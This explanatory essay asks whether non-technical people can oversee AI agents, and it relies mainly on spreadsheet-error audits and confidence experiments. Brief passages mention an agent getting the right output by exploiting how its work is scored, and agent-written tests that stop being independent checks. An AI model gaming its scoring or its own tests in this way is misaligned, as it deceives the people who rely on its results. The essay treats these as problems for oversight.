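# Can people oversee AI agents whose work they lack the skill to check?

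## What it means to oversee work one cannot check

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as editing a workbook, analysing a table of sales or writing and running a program. People with no technical training now give agents work that they could not do themselves, and then have to accept or reject the result. Researchers were studying whether people can tell good work from bad before AI agents existed, and much of that research is about spreadsheets.

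Suppose a marketing manager at a company that sells televisions has 27 weeks of figures on sales, prices, promotions and advertising. She asks an agent to forecast next quarter's sales and recommend a price. A few minutes later she has a finished workbook and a clear one-page summary. The summary names the two statistical models the agent compared, explains why one is better and gives a figure for each week. She has a budget meeting that afternoon and must decide whether to use the agent's work.

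Although the manager is invented, the flaws that might be in her workbook are real. Most of those below come from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), in which Virk and Liu asked marketing and sales professionals what was wrong with AI analyses of data like hers.

### Principal and agent

In economics, a principal is someone who has another party, the agent, act on their behalf. Here the agent is the AI system, and the principal is the person it works for, who must accept or reject the result. A non-expert principal is one who could not have done the work and cannot judge it by reading it. The definition needs both conditions because many people who could never write a formula can still follow one.

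The economic theory of delegation is mostly about information: the agent knows things the principal does not, and watching the agent closely costs too much. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this theory to AI and notes that these costs typically rise when the task includes activities "which a principal cannot perform themselves". It distinguishes a gap in skill from a gap in information. The manager mainly lacks skill, since she can click on any formula in the workbook but doing so would not help her.

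AI safety researchers call a related problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. No system broadly exceeded human abilities at the time, so the paper proposed studying the problem on tasks where specialists succeed but both unaided laypeople and the AI fail. The manager faces a version of this problem even though the AI isn't superhuman. A statistician might find the flaw in ten minutes, but the manager has to make the decision.

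### Skill, knowledge and time

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* that data analysis requires knowledge of the field, statistical expertise and programming skill. A principal may be short of any of these, or may have them all but no time to check the work.

The first skill a manager may lack is skill in the method, meaning the statistics or the code. One analysis in Virk and Liu's study recommended a model because it had the lower mean squared error, about 133,936,095. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between what a model predicts and what happened. Its square root, here about 11,573, is in the same units as sales, so a manager who knew to take it could compare it with an ordinary week's sales and judge whether the forecast was useful. A manager without that knowledge could not interpret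 the figure, even though it is her main evidence of the model's quality. She could also miss that a procedure fails to answer the question. Asked what drives growth over several weeks, the AI compared each week's sales with the same week's marketing, when it should have looked at marketing in the weeks before.

Knowing the field helps people catch a different set of mistakes. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) separates domain logic errors, which come from misunderstanding a subject such as accounting, from pure logic errors, which come from misusing mathematics or logic in general. The manager is better placed to catch domain logic errors. In one analysis, an AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. In another, an AI proposed to maximise sales by adjusting, among other things, how often people saw a competitor's advertising online,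 which a company cannot control. A programmer with no background in marketing could read every line of the code and miss both mistakes. But people who know the field can miss such mistakes too, and most of Virk and Liu's professionals did not notice that the analysis left out holidays.

Lack of time can hide any kind of error, because reviewers miss whatever is in the parts they don't open. A statistician with five minutes before the meeting is therefore not much better placed than the manager for that decision. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites a survey of 72 people who built spreadsheets at four firms, in which the average model had 6,000 cells. At ten seconds a cell, reading one through would take nearly 17 hours. Agents make this worse because they produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi,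 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention.

People can spot some flaws without knowing statistics or marketing. Virk and Liu's AI had to say how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Comparing the answer with the question is enough to see the gap, yet many people missed it. Errors of omission are harder to spot because there is no cell to click on, and the professionals noticed them less often than faulty logic on the page.

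### Process, result and worker

The manager can check how the agent did the work, what came out, or how far the agent deserves her trust.

Checking the process means reading the formulas or the code. In 2000 Panko judged cell-by-cell inspection to be the only technique shown to reduce spreadsheet errors, though even careful inspectors miss many of them. A non-expert principal by definition cannot do most of this checking, but she can do some. Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026), in *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, set five requirements for a reusable spreadsheet: each input sits in its own cell, formulas do the calculating, no formula has numbers typed into it, everything has a label, and the calculations are accurate. A person with minimal training can confirm the first four by switching Excel to show its formulas. Accuracy is harder to confirm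 because it takes either skilled reading or test cases with known answers, and those test cases usually do not exist because people tend to build models for problems nobody has modelled before.

Checking the result means asking whether the number looks right or whether the app runs. Grossman and his co-authors found a case where this works very well. They asked an add-on to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a workbook totalling a man's spending on apples over a month. The workbook contained made-up but plausible prices and quantities, with no price above $1.20 and no more than 13 apples a day. But its formula multiplied the wrong pair of columns and put total spending at about $1,352, while the daily costs in the same sheet add up to about $160. Someone who can't read formulas could still tell that $1,352 is too much for a month of apples.

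Gu and colleagues describe an imaginary analyst, Alex, who wants to know how many different products bought in November were returned. Alex asks an AI assistant how many "items" were returned, and it answers five. Alex reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. But the assistant counted units returned instead of distinct products. The right answer is two, though five is just as believable. Alex learns of the mistake only by comparing notes with Jane and Kate, who had done the analysis by hand.

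The two cases differ in whether the reader has an independent expectation precise enough for a wrong answer to violate it. A sales forecast is closer to Alex's case, because the true figure isn't known until the quarter ends and many wrong forecasts fall within the range a manager would believe. Panko doubted the value of looking over results for reasonableness and called it a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does not cure. Silent defects in software, which cause no crash, warning or failed test, are similarly hard to spot. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with a coding agent that people often missed them while feeling highly confident. An agent can also produce the right output for the wrong reason, for instance by exploiting the way its work is scored, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) concludes that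 users need to review the agent's steps as well as its output.

Checking the worker means considering the agent's track record rather than just this workbook, or asking someone else for a second opinion. This is appealing because it takes no skill in statistics. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described inspecting an AI's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. But a track record helps only if the principal could judge the earlier work and the worker stays the same. Grossman and colleagues got different spreadsheets from the same request on separate runs, and the tool kept changing during their three-month project. A second opinion has to be independent to be worth much. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when an agent writes both a program and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user now has to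 check whether they capture what she wanted.

### Spreadsheets as a precedent

People have been in the manager's position for some forty years. Without training in programming, they have built calculations in spreadsheets and approved them, often with nobody else inspecting the formulas. Panko estimated in 2000 that tens of millions of managers and professionals created hundreds of millions of spreadsheets a year. In one survey he cites, 42% of 256 spreadsheet developers said the most senior user of their figures was their chief executive. Testing was rare, and any controls companies had were mostly informal.

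*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) studies 121 publicly reported incidents from 1995 to 2026. At Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1995, a tax accountant left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss, which turned it into a gain, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had promised to shareholders. The mistake involved no advanced mathematics, but nothing in the process checked the cell. Thorne and Collins borrow a description of such home-made computing as the "dark matter" of corporate IT, vast and largely invisible to the people who are supposed to manage it.

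The practice is old enough that researchers have had time to measure it. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that errors are rare in any one cell, but that a large model's bottom-line figures very likely contain at least one. It also reports that errors are extremely hard to find and that people who build spreadsheets are far too confident in them. Much of this could apply to spreadsheets that an agent builds.

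The comparison is weak in one important respect, because spreadsheet authors wrote the work themselves. They may have typed the wrong formula, but they knew what they meant by it and had the data in front of them. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term intent matching for expressing what one wants and checking that the system understood it. Someone working alone only has to check that she is using a feature correctly, and someone who asks a colleague can discuss a misunderstanding with that colleague. With an AI tool, the paper argues, intent matching is neither wholly the user's job nor something two people work out together. Alex's five products are a failure of intent matching. Jane filtered her own spreadsheet until two rows were left, and could see that each was a product.

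Thorne and Collins similarly write that AI "changes the conditions of authorship". They expect generated formulas to contain fewer typing slips, perhaps, but also mistakes that repeat wherever the formula is reused. So the error rates of human authors do not apply directly to agents, and could be too high or too low. An agent's spreadsheet may be most like one inherited from someone else. In 2026 officials ran the Hobart Cup, a 2,400-metre horse race, about 37 metres short. Experienced staff had known that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction, but they had left, and their successors did not know about it. A principal who opens an agent's workbook is in much the same position as those successors, except that there may never have been a colleague who knew what needed correcting.

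### Four answers, and what evidence could settle them

People who have thought about this problem give four rather different answers.

- Oversight by non-experts fails, and someone with the relevant skill has to check. Grossman and colleagues conclude that users must be able to evaluate the formulas, so that the tools they tried do not suit novices.
- A principal can judge results without reading the work. In Sozai's *Vibe coding in prod*, the transcript of a 2025 talk, the Anthropic researcher Erik Schluntz compares the user to a chief executive who spot-checks an accountant's figures, though he adds that people with no technical background should not try to build a whole business this way.
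- Other AI systems can do the checking. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studies weaker systems that supervise stronger ones, and finds that success declines as the gap between them widens.
- Agents will become reliable enough that checking matters little. Both Mitchell and colleagues and Wang and colleagues set out versions of this view in order to argue against it.

The disagreement is partly about how likely the workbook is to contain an error that matters and how likely the manager is to miss it. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance that she takes a bad forecast into her meeting. If one workbook in ten had such an error and she caught half of them, she would use a bad forecast one time in twenty. The fourth answer relies on the first probability being low, while the others are ways to reduce the second. Different kinds of study provide evidence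 about each.

In an audit, a specialist counts the errors in workbooks that an organisation actually uses. These are errors that the people who built and approved the workbooks missed. The count is a minimum, because the auditor may miss some too, and Panko notes that most audits reported only the substantive errors.

Experiments can measure the detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that a checker finds. Researchers either plant the errors themselves (seeded errors) or set a problem with a known solution. This makes the setting artificial, and checkers may do better in it than they would at work. Virk and Liu, for example, told their participants with every task that the AI often makes mistakes and offered the three best a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay, whereas few managers get such warnings and bonuses when they read a forecast.

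Benchmarks run agents through a fixed set of tasks and score the output, usually against an answer key. They are the best source on how often the tested models go wrong on the tested tasks. Wang and colleagues' main complaint is that benchmarks leave out the person who receives the work. A benchmark can therefore show that an agent fails 10% of the time without showing whether anyone would have noticed.

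Field reports, such as the incidents that Thorne and Collins collected, prove that an error in a single spreadsheet cell can lead to a cancelled dividend, but they cannot show how often this happens. Thorne and Collins warn that their cases over-represent severe and public failures and under-represent quiet errors and near misses. If the manager notices that the forecast has left out Christmas and fixes it, the error won't appear in any archive.

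## Spreadsheet audits and error-finding experiments

Researchers have estimated both probabilities in the manager's problem for spreadsheets that people built: how likely a workbook is to contain an error, and how likely a checker is to find it. Their papers repeatedly report that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors and that people who inspect a spreadsheet find about 63% of its errors. The 63% figure has been fairly consistent across experiments, but the 94% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error.

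### Audits of spreadsheets in use

In 2000 Panko listed seven audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. The audits covered 367 spreadsheets and found errors in only 24% of them. But 273 of the 367 came from one set of small-business tax returns in Britain, reported by Butler, who counted an error only if the business owed more tax because of it. In the audits from 1997 onwards, 91% of 54 spreadsheets had errors.

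*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examines this evidence audit by audit. The evidence includes audits by the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG and by researchers such as Davies and Ikin, as well as Lawrence and Lee's report on professional reviews of project-finance models. The table lists these audits, followed by two that Powell and his co-authors carried out.

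| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin | 19 | 21% | Serious errors |
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| Lawrence and Lee | 30 | 100% | Issues raised on first drafts |
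| Powell and colleagues, without developers | 50 | 94% | Six types of error, including numbers typed into formulas |
| Powell and colleagues, with developers | 25 | 64% | Errors that held up after interviews with the developers |

The share of spreadsheets reported to have errors can depend heavily on how an error is defined. Four of Davies and Ikin's 19 spreadsheets had major errors, which gives the 21% in the table. But only five had no errors at all, so the same audit could support a figure of 74% if any error counted. KPMG found major errors in 91% of the spreadsheets it examined, whereas consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko in 2003 that about 5% had serious ones. Most of the auditors gave little or no definition of an error, so nobody can reconcile the 91% and 5% figures.

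The cell error rate, which is the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error, is also hard to establish. Some studies divide by all cells and others only by cells with formulas. Panko found an average rate of 5.2% across 43 spreadsheets, and later work such as *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) repeats both this figure and the 94%. But 30 of the 43 spreadsheets came from Lawrence and Lee. Their figure of 6.9% is the share of formulas that an auditor wanted to ask the developer about, and it comes from first drafts that later went through an average of six revisions. The same method of averaging gives about 1.3% for the other 13 spreadsheets.

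Even that lower figure includes cells in which no number was wrong. Clermont and colleagues audited three large workbooks at an industrial firm and classed 1,832 cells, or 3% of the total, as errors. Only 241 of these, or 0.4% of all cells, held a quantitative error, meaning one that makes a figure wrong now. The rest held qualitative errors, which are risky practices that could produce a wrong figure later.

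Powell, Baker and Lawson described their own method in much more detail in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008). They trained students and recent graduates, who already knew Excel, for about ten hours each. These auditors ran two error-checking programs on each of 50 working spreadsheets, then read every formula they had not already reviewed. They found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets and in 4,855 of 270,722 formula cells, or 1.8%. Only 483 separate mistakes caused all of these errors, because a wrong formula copied along a row is wrong in every cell. The most common mistake was hard-coding, or typing a number into a formula. A hard-coded formula can give the right result today, and without such cells the error rate falls to about 1%.

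*Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examines how errors affected spreadsheet results. Two auditors checked each of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and raised 381 issues. Discussing these with the people who built the spreadsheets left 117 errors. Of these, 47 had no effect on any result, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell held the same value as the right one. Another 47 changed the affected figure by less than 10%. Four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error was over $100 million.

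Quality varied greatly between offices. All five spreadsheets from a small consulting company had no errors, while two from another organisation accounted for 66 of the 117. The stakes did not explain the difference. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled doctors and nurses at a medical practice, where a mistake would at worst have given someone two shifts in a row. A large financial firm used some of the most error-prone spreadsheets to calculate tax liabilities in the billions.

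### What auditors miss and whose spreadsheets they see

Powell's team spent an average of 3.25 hours auditing each of the 50 spreadsheets, including the time to record and classify errors. Half of the spreadsheets had about 1,300 formulas or more, although most of the formulas were copies. The auditors could not talk to the developers, and they sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong. They also could not check the data, which was mostly undocumented, or tell whether the developer had set up the right problem. Powell and colleagues write that mistakes in setting up the problem may be the most consequential.

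*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* compares this pace with inspections that took about a person-week each and found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells. It adds that no audit of working spreadsheets had several people inspect the same one separately, which would have let researchers estimate how many errors they all missed. Suppose one inspector finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with six on both lists. The first inspector found six of the second's ten, or 60%. If the first inspector also found 60% of all the errors, the spreadsheet has about 20. The two lists together contain 16 distinct errors, so about four remain undetected.

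Auditors can also overcount errors. Fewer than a third of the 381 issues in the 25 spreadsheets turned out to be errors once the developers had explained their work. Some developers had known that a formula "wasn't quite right" and left it alone because it gave the right answer. An outsider who cannot ask the developer may report such a formula as a mistake.

None of the samples is random, and the selection could bias the results in either direction. Powell's team asked volunteers for spreadsheets they had built in the past year and understood well, so the 25 spreadsheets may be better than average. British tax auditors screened out spreadsheets that looked low-risk before inspecting the others in detail, so the ones they inspected may be worse than average. Lawrence and Lee's project-finance models averaged 2,182 different formulas, far more than most office spreadsheets contain.

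*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) reports that studies since 1995 had together found errors in 84% of 163 working spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet accurately estimate how common errors are, though they note that nobody who has examined spreadsheets directly has found errors to be rare or harmless. A cell error rate of 1% to 2% is a reasonable working figure for spreadsheets in use, but it excludes errors the auditors missed.

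### Building small spreadsheets in the laboratory

In a development experiment, researchers describe a problem in words and ask people to build a spreadsheet that solves it. The problem has a known solution, so the researchers can find every error. Panko collected results from 998 people, from complete novices to experienced developers, who built 1,170 spreadsheets. Of these spreadsheets, 51% contained errors, even though most had only 25 to 50 cells.

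One objection was that the problems had been too hard or had needed specialist knowledge. Panko responded in *Hitting the Wall* by setting an easy problem, a bid to build a wall, that needed almost no specialist knowledge. Of the 72 business students who tried it, 38% produced a spreadsheet with an error, even though only 1.7% of the students' cells were wrong. Panko and Sprague later gave a similar problem to undergraduates, MBA students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. The shares with errors were 35%, 35% and 24%, respectively. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

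Working together helped more. When Panko and Halverson set a more demanding problem, 86% of people working alone made at least one error, compared with 27% of groups of three. There were only 15 groups, but the difference is large.

Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory error rates to spreadsheets used in offices. Office spreadsheets are usually much larger, their builders may know the subject well, and people use them repeatedly, so some errors are found. Laboratory spreadsheets are small and nobody uses them afterwards. Across 14 experiments with people working alone, the average cell error rate was 3.9%, which is higher than the rate found in most careful audits. The difference could mean that organisations correct some of their errors or that auditors miss some, and there is no way to tell which from these two kinds of study.

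### How many errors people find

Most error-detection experiments use planted errors. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. Participants found about 55% of the errors on average. The researchers distinguished domain errors, such as a misunderstanding of depreciation, from device errors, such as a wrong cell reference in a depreciation formula. People with accounting expertise found more errors overall. Spreadsheet expertise made people faster but, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, did not help them find more errors.

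That result is mildly encouraging for a manager who knows her business better than she knows Excel, but other evidence is less encouraging. In web surveys by Purser and Chadwick, experienced spreadsheet users found a much higher percentage of errors than novices did. Purser and Chadwick also gave people a classification of error types before they searched. This helped them notice poor practices, but they found fewer of the errors that made a number wrong.

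Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, asked 113 MBA students to look for eight planted errors, on paper or on screen, with or without the formulas. The students found about half. Those working on paper found more errors than those working on screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers. Giving checkers access to the workings may therefore not be enough to improve the check, even when they are business students who have presumably used formulas before.

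People found a slightly higher share of the errors in the next two experiments. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) used a method from professional programming in which inspectors go through the work piece by piece, and he took steps to stop his 60 students from rushing. Working alone, the students found 63% of eight planted errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. In an experiment by Howe and Simkin (2006), people found 67% of the planted errors and had significantly more trouble with errors in formulas than with other kinds. The personal characteristics that Howe and Simkin examined explained little of why some people found more errors than others.

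Aurigemma and Panko report that the 982 participants in eight experiments found 63% of the errors overall. A later count, covering nine experiments and over 1,000 people, puts the rate at 60%. Rates in individual studies range from about a third in an early experiment by Panko and Halverson to two thirds in Howe and Simkin's.

Powell and colleagues object that most of the participants had no training in how to look for errors, so the experiments may be weak evidence of what a good auditor could do. But untrained checkers are the right comparison for a non-expert principal. The experiments probably overestimate how well she would do, because the participants knew that their job was to find mistakes and their spreadsheets were small enough to read from beginning to end.

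### Which errors escape

The 63% average combines very different rates for different errors. Anderson (2004) planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' experience to find them. They found 37% of the errors overall. More than half noticed a sum that covered the wrong range of cells, and 38% noticed a formula that added when it should have multiplied. Only 15% noticed a number that Excel was storing as text, and 6% found a mistake in a lookup function, which fetches a value from a table. Fewer than 60% of the participants found any given error, and nobody found all 15.

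*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rough detection rates for three broad groups of errors: 85% to 99% for slips, such as typing a wrong digit or pointing to the wrong cell; 40% to 60% for errors in the reasoning behind a formula; and close to zero for errors in the overall model, including things its author left out. These figures combine several kinds of study and make detection rates look more uniform than they are. Only 55% of Anderson's participants noticed that someone had typed "25" where the formula needed cell C25, and only 32% noticed a typing error in the data.

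Omissions are common as well as hard to spot. Brown and Gould asked nine experienced developers to build 27 spreadsheets, and 44% had errors when omissions were excluded and 63% when they were included. In the wall problem, 53% of all errors were omissions, partly because Panko's wording gave the crew size, the number of days and the hours per day in a single passage, and people forgot to multiply by one of them.

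Yet the error that Anderson's participants found most often, at 58%, was also an omission, a formula that left out a variable. This may be because some omissions leave a clue. If a spreadsheet lists the price of delivery but leaves it out of the total cost, a careful reader can notice the unused cell. There is no such cell if the spreadsheet's author never thought of delivery, so the reader has to think of it herself. The holidays missing from the sales analyses in Virk and Liu's study were this harder kind of omission.

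Using a spreadsheet does not reliably reveal its errors either. Teo and Tan had people build a spreadsheet, then change some of its assumptions to see what would happen. Only 13 of 70 corrected any of their earlier errors in the second exercise, and the group made enough new ones to raise the total.

### Errors that nobody planted

All these detection rates would mislead if planted errors were easier to find than real ones. Programmers have long known that realistic errors are hard to invent, because people tend to plant mistakes that are simple to define. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, avoided this problem by using errors that people had made by accident. Business students had built spreadsheets forecasting two years of income for an imaginary company. The researchers took 44 of these spreadsheets,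 which contained 97 errors, and gave each one to a different student to inspect. The inspectors did not know whether their spreadsheet had any errors.

Inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%, which is close to the rates for planted errors. Most of the errors (81) were planning errors, where the author had the wrong idea before typing anything, and inspectors found 48% of these. They found 69% of the 16 execution errors, where the author had the right idea but entered it wrongly. (The paper's discussion once gives 48% as the rate for all errors, but its results table shows that the figure covers only planning errors.) The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 16 execution errors, but its direction fits the other experiments.

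Error-checking software did far worse. Five students with more training ran Excel's own error checker and a commercial program, Spreadsheet Professional, on the same spreadsheets. They already knew where the errors were and only had to record whether the software had flagged them, giving it the benefit of the doubt. Across 97 errors, five students and two programs, they recorded five useful flags out of a possible 970, all from the same student.

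This is probably because such software looks for oddities on the sheet. It can miss a formula that is well formed and consistent with its neighbours but based on a wrong idea, just as a spelling checker will catch "theb" but not "them" typed in place of "then". Programs had seemed much better in earlier tests with planted errors. Nixon and O'Hara reported that the best program caught over 80% of the errors, but the person who judged most of the results had planted them and knew where to look.

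Such software worked much better for Powell and colleagues. In their 50 working spreadsheets, the programs led auditors to about four fifths of the mistakes they recorded, and reading the remaining formulas turned up only 18%. Several differences could explain the better result. Their auditors relied heavily on coloured maps of each sheet, which show where a formula breaks the pattern around it, and Aurigemma and Panko did not test the maps. Powell's team also counted hard-coding, which software can recognise easily. And with little time and no access to the developers, the auditors may have missed many planning errors, which would overstate the software's share. Even in their study, the automatic tests missed 64% of the error cells, and 90% of the flags were on cells with nothing wrong.

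A program that finds broken patterns in formulas is still worth running for someone who cannot read them. But a clean result is only weak evidence that the spreadsheet's author understood the problem.

### How many errors remain after checking

A small error rate per formula can make an error somewhere in the workbook likely. If each of n formulas has probability p of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2%, that is 18% for ten formulas and 87% for 100. The count n should include only formulas that someone wrote from scratch, since copies of a correct formula are usually correct too.

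The formula works well for the wall problem. The students made about 0.4 errors per spreadsheet at a rate of 1.7% per cell, which implies roughly 24 cells per spreadsheet. For that size, the formula predicts that about a third of the spreadsheets would contain errors, and 38% did. It works less well for office spreadsheets because some people and firms make many errors and others make hardly any, so fewer spreadsheets contain an error than the average rate would suggest.

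Not every error matters. In Powell's 25 spreadsheets, only 19 of the 117 errors are known to have changed a figure by 10% or more. If the same proportion held in a workbook with 100 formulas and a 2% error rate, the chance of at least one error that large would be about 28%, compared with 87% for an error of any size. The estimate is rough because developers may have caught their largest mistakes before the auditors arrived, but 28% is still a high risk for a budget decision.

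Suppose someone inspects the 100-formula workbook, finds 63% of the errors and corrects them without making new ones. The error rate per formula falls from 2% to 0.74%, and the chance that at least one error remains falls from 87% to 52%. A second inspector who finds 63% of the errors the first one missed would bring that chance down to 24%, and a third who did the same would bring it to about 10%.

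Panko's 1999 experiment shows why these last two figures are too hopeful. After his 60 students had inspected the spreadsheet alone, they met in groups of three to inspect it again. If the members of each group had found errors independently, their combined lists would have held 95% of the errors. The groups ended up with 83%. No group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone, and one group dropped an error that a member had caught. So the students must have tended to miss the same errors.

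This happens whenever some errors are harder to find than others. If half the errors are easy, with 95% of inspectors finding each one, and half are hard, with only 31% finding each one, the average inspector finds 63% of all errors. But nearly all the errors the first inspector misses are hard, and the second has only a 31% chance of finding each hard error. Three inspectors would together find about 84%, very close to what Panko's groups found. In the 100-formula workbook, the chance that an error remains after two inspectors would be 38% instead of 24%.

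Additional checkers do help, and Panko found that groups gained most on the errors hardest to detect. How much they help depends on whether the checkers know different things. A colleague from the marketing manager's department would probably miss the same flaws in the statistical model that she does, but a statistician might catch them.

Thorough inspection is also slow. Aurigemma and Panko write that commercial inspections take a team of three to five people, with each person spending an average of about 50 hours. Even a team of three would need about 150 hours, nearly four weeks of full-time work for one person, to check a spreadsheet that an agent can now produce in minutes.

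## Confidence measured against accuracy

The marketing manager will check her forecast until she feels sure enough to stop, rather than spend 150 hours inspecting it. It therefore matters whether people who feel sure are usually right. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of her answers gets about 80% of them right. People who build spreadsheets are badly calibrated, and most recent experiments find that people who answer questions with the help of AI are too.

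### Ways of measuring overconfidence

Early studies measured confidence with rating scales. In Brown and Gould's 1987 experiment, 63% of the spreadsheets had errors and each of the nine developers made at least one error, yet on average they rated themselves "quite confident" of their accuracy. Panko (2003) points out in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* that this was four on a five-point scale, which might mean only moderate confidence. "Quite confident" doesn't correspond to a particular error rate, so nobody can calculate how overconfident the developers were.

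Panko instead asked people for the probability that they had made an error, which he could compare with an error rate. People do not reason consistently about probabilities, which weakens this measure. In one experiment his students put the chance of an error in any single cell at 12.5% on average. If that were right, a spreadsheet of 42 cells would be 99.6% likely to contain an error. Yet after building a spreadsheet of about that size, the same students put the chance of an error anywhere in it at about 41%.

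A single estimate of the chance of an error is also hard to mark right or wrong, because a spreadsheet either has an error or doesn't. Researchers therefore compare a group's average estimate with the share of the group who made errors. The two can match even when everyone is completely wrong about their own work. For example, if five of ten people make an error but put their chance of one at 0%, and the other five make none but put theirs at 100%, the average estimate is 50%, the same as the actual error rate.

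### Panko's two experiments

Panko's first experiment used the income-statement exercise in which 86% of business students working alone and 27% of groups of three made errors. The students had to forecast a company's income for two years. Afterwards, the 35 students who had worked alone estimated the chance that they had made an error. Their average estimate was 18%, half of them put it at 10% or less, and none put it as high as 86%.

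Students in groups put the chance that they had made an error at 13%, about half the actual rate. They were no less confident than the students working alone, but they were better calibrated because they made fewer errors. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked which of those who had worked alone thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised a hand.

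The second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Each of 55 students built two spreadsheets, a slightly harder version of the income statement and the bid to build a wall. Before starting, 28 read in bold type that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the income statement and 40% on the wall. The other 27 got no warning. The table gives students' average estimate of their chance of making an error, before and after building, and the share who made one.

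| Task and group | Expected before | Expected after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income statement, no warning | 40% | 30% | 85% |
| Income statement, warned | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| Wall, no warning | 34% | 31% | 52% |
| Wall, warned | 53% | 34% | 46% |

After finishing, students who had received no warning expected almost the same error rate on both tasks, although errors were far more common on the income statement. Psychologists use the term "hard-easy effect" for this pattern, in which accuracy falls a lot as a task gets harder but confidence falls only a little. A person's confidence is therefore most misleading on tasks where errors are most likely.

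The warning clearly lowered the students' confidence before they started. Much of the effect lasted on the income statement, where the gap between expected and actual errors shrank from 55 percentage points to 16, but the effect had almost disappeared by the time they finished the wall.

The evidence that the warning reduced errors is weaker. Seven of the 28 warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27. In *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko reports this difference as statistically significant, but he tested only for an improvement. The difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a test for a change in either direction. The difference in errors was also not significant on either task alone. Panko concludes that the warning reduced errors somewhat, but not enough to make building spreadsheets safe.

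In a 2002 doctoral experiment, Justin Goo gave spreadsheet builders feedback. Panko's *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?* reports that the feedback lowered overconfidence somewhat but produced no statistically significant drop in errors. Learning that errors are likely may persuade people to look for them, but it doesn't make the errors easier to find. Panko's warning also gave students an error rate for the task they were about to do, whereas a general notice that an AI can make mistakes gives no error rate for the task at hand.

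### Why people are too confident

Panko's main explanation is that people know only about the errors they fix. Someone who has corrected five mistakes while building a spreadsheet has reason to think she is good at catching them. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, he compares such people to Little Jack Horner, the boy in the nursery rhyme who pulls out a plum and congratulates himself.

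The students became more confident as they worked. Across both groups and both tasks, their average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before building to 38% afterwards. But Panko does not report how many errors they fixed while building, and finishing the job might in itself have made them feel better about it. He also cites a simulator study in which skilled ships' officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels. Each time they avoided a collision, they became more confident in their skill.

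There are at least two rival explanations, both of which Panko discusses. One is that checking is tedious. The other is that skipping the check always saves time, while errors seldom have consequences for the builder. Similarly, drivers who speed arrive sooner every time and rarely crash.

Tedium and low stakes explain why people don't check their work, but they explain less well why people misjudge the risk when asked. A student who found checking too dull, or who had nothing to lose, could still have said that her spreadsheet was probably wrong. Panko connects tedium with confidence by suggesting that people facing an unpleasant task may persuade themselves that it isn't necessary, much as some patients deny that they are seriously ill.

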